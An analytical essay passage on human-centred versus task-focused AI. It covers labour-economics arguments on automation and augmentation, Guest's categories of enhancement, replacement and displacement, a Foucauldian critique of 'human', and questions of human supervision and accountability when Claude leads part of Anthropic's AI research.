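Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that focusing too much on human-like AI weakens workers. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. As machines become better substitutes for people, Brynjolfsson argues, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI augments people instead, they keep the power to insist on a share of what it produces. He also expects augmentation to create far more value eventually, because it makes new products and services possible, but he thinks technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate.

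For example, suppose a technician and a machine together produce £150 worth of work an hour. If the machine can produce nothing alone, the company loses £150 for every hour the technician refuses to work, so the technician can bargain for a good part of it. If the machine can produce £140 alone, the company loses only £10 an hour and will not pay the technician more than that, even though the two together still produce £150.

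The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a related case in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, wages depend less on average productivity than on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. Suppose ten workers make 1,000 parts a day, and new machinery lets two make the same number. Average output rises from 100 parts per worker to 500, but a third worker might add nothing, so the company has no reason to hire one. Acemoglu and Johnson favour technology that helps workers or creates new tasks for them. They add that workers need bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

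An economist could object that automation often creates jobs elsewhere, for instance by lowering prices and leaving customers with more to spend. Septiandri and colleagues cite research by Mann and Püttmann on American patents granted between 1976 and 2014, which found that automation was associated with fewer jobs in manufacturing but more in services. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo accept that large productivity gains can make up for the jobs automation removes. They are more worried about "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but raises productivity too little to create much new work.

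Automation may also do less harm where employers cannot fill vacancies. Septiandri and colleagues found that industries whose tasks matched more AI patents also had higher vacancy rates in 2022. The correlation was 0.58 after they excluded one unusual industry. Kim and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.73 for disruptive patents. Neither result shows that AI filled the vacancies, or that the workers it replaced could do the vacant jobs.

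Evidence from older technology gives some support to both sides. Septiandri and colleagues used their method to estimate that, between 1980 and 2010, robots reduced employment in the exposed occupations by 9% and wages by 4%, while software reduced them by 10% and 7%. New jobs may still have appeared in other occupations, and these estimates do not show how language models will affect jobs or wages.

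A government that wanted to encourage augmentation would also have to distinguish it from automation. Constantinides and Quercia concede that the line between the two is blurry, since automating one task can free a person for more complex ones. A tax on automation might therefore fall on tools that help workers, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their products as augmentation.

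The arguments of Brynjolfsson, and of Acemoglu and Johnson, mainly concern which tools companies should develop. Even if they are right, they give little reason to keep a person in a task that a machine already does better alone. If the person makes the result worse, their marginal productivity in that task is negative, and a law preserving the job would not change that. Any bargaining power the person has would have to come from other tasks, from ownership of the machines or from politics.

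### Does all AI involve people?

These arguments assume that a machine can work without people. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, disputes this. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, defines AI as any relationship in which an object appears to do some of a person's cognitive labour, so an abacus or an alarm clock can count. Modern AI also depends on people whom its users never see, including poorly paid workers who refine its output. Guest concludes that all AI involves human cognition, and divides its relationships with people into three kinds:

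- Enhancement is beneficial. People who use an abacus, for instance, get better at mental arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral, because the object takes over some work without harming anyone's skill.
- Displacement is harmful. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add may never learn properly.

Human-centred and task-focused design remain distinct even if we accept the persuasive claim that all AI involves people. A mammogram classifier learns from examinations that people took and diagnosed, and a hospital decides how to use it, but its designers can declare it a success without knowing whether any radiologist performs better with it.

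Guest's three categories partly rename the contrast between augmentation and automation, but they also improve on it. They depend on who is using a system and what happens to that person's skill, so a calculator that saves time for an adult can harm a child. They also draw attention to hidden workers, whom a human-centred team might overlook if it studied only users.

The boundaries between the categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Guest describes an adult's use of a calculator as probably enhancement in one place and neutral in another. Applying the categories also requires a value judgment. LumineticsCore takes over a specialist's reading of photographs, but anyone calling that harmful or neutral would have to consider the patients who get an earlier diagnosis as well as the specialist's skill.

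Guest classes using language models for essays, image generators for art and chatbots for companionship as displacement in every case. That is hard to reconcile with her view that a calculator's effect depends on the user. An experienced writer who asks a model to criticise a draft may lose no skill, while a student who submits the model's essay probably learns very little. Trials in which physicians scored better with a language model do not refute her, because they measured how the physicians performed with help, not the skill they kept. Guest also rejects benchmarks as meaningful evidence, so she would probably not accept higher scores as a rebuttal.

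### Which human is at the centre?

Another objection concerns the word "human" itself. *We’re only human after all* (Ryan, 2024) examines 20 texts on human-centred AI using the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that the concept of "man" as both the investigator and the object of investigation is fairly recent and might one day disappear. People in earlier periods might have thought of themselves as mortals or as souls awaiting judgement.

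Ryan applies this to the hope that people and AI will merge their abilities. If designers treat a person with AI as the normal human, they may place less value on people who cannot or do not want to use it. He points out that definitions of what is human carry judgements about worth and have excluded people. He also challenges the assumption that more human control over AI will reduce harmful bias.

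This criticism applies most strongly to broad promises to put "humanity" at the centre, which can hide conflicts between groups. For example, a system that gives welfare officials more control may leave applicants with less. The criticism matters less to an engineer who names the people concerned and measures what happens to them. A requirement such as "Drillers shall identify the cause of a warning within one minute" does not depend on a theory of human nature. Somebody still has to decide whose performance and interests the specification includes, because that choice cannot be settled by running a trial.

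### Research that Claude leads

AI companies now face these questions in their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

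A rising share does not show that Claude does this research better alone. Anthropic might give it more work because it is faster or cheaper, or because researchers want to spend their time on something else. To apply the task-focused argument, the company would have to compare similar projects led by people, by Claude under supervision and by Claude alone. Some research results take months to judge, so even that comparison could miss serious mistakes.

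If Claude proved better alone, Anthropic would still have to answer for the work, and its researchers might still want to understand it. They could study finished projects in parallel without slowing the research, although a company racing rivals may be reluctant to pay for that. Legitimacy matters more here than in reading mammograms, because the research helps to build more capable AI systems that will affect people outside the company. Deciding how quickly to build them partly means deciding how much risk those people should bear, and nobody can decide that from Claude's success rate. Outsiders would learn more about the human role if Anthropic also published how often supervisors stopped or redirected Claude's work, and how often they could explain its results without Claude's help.
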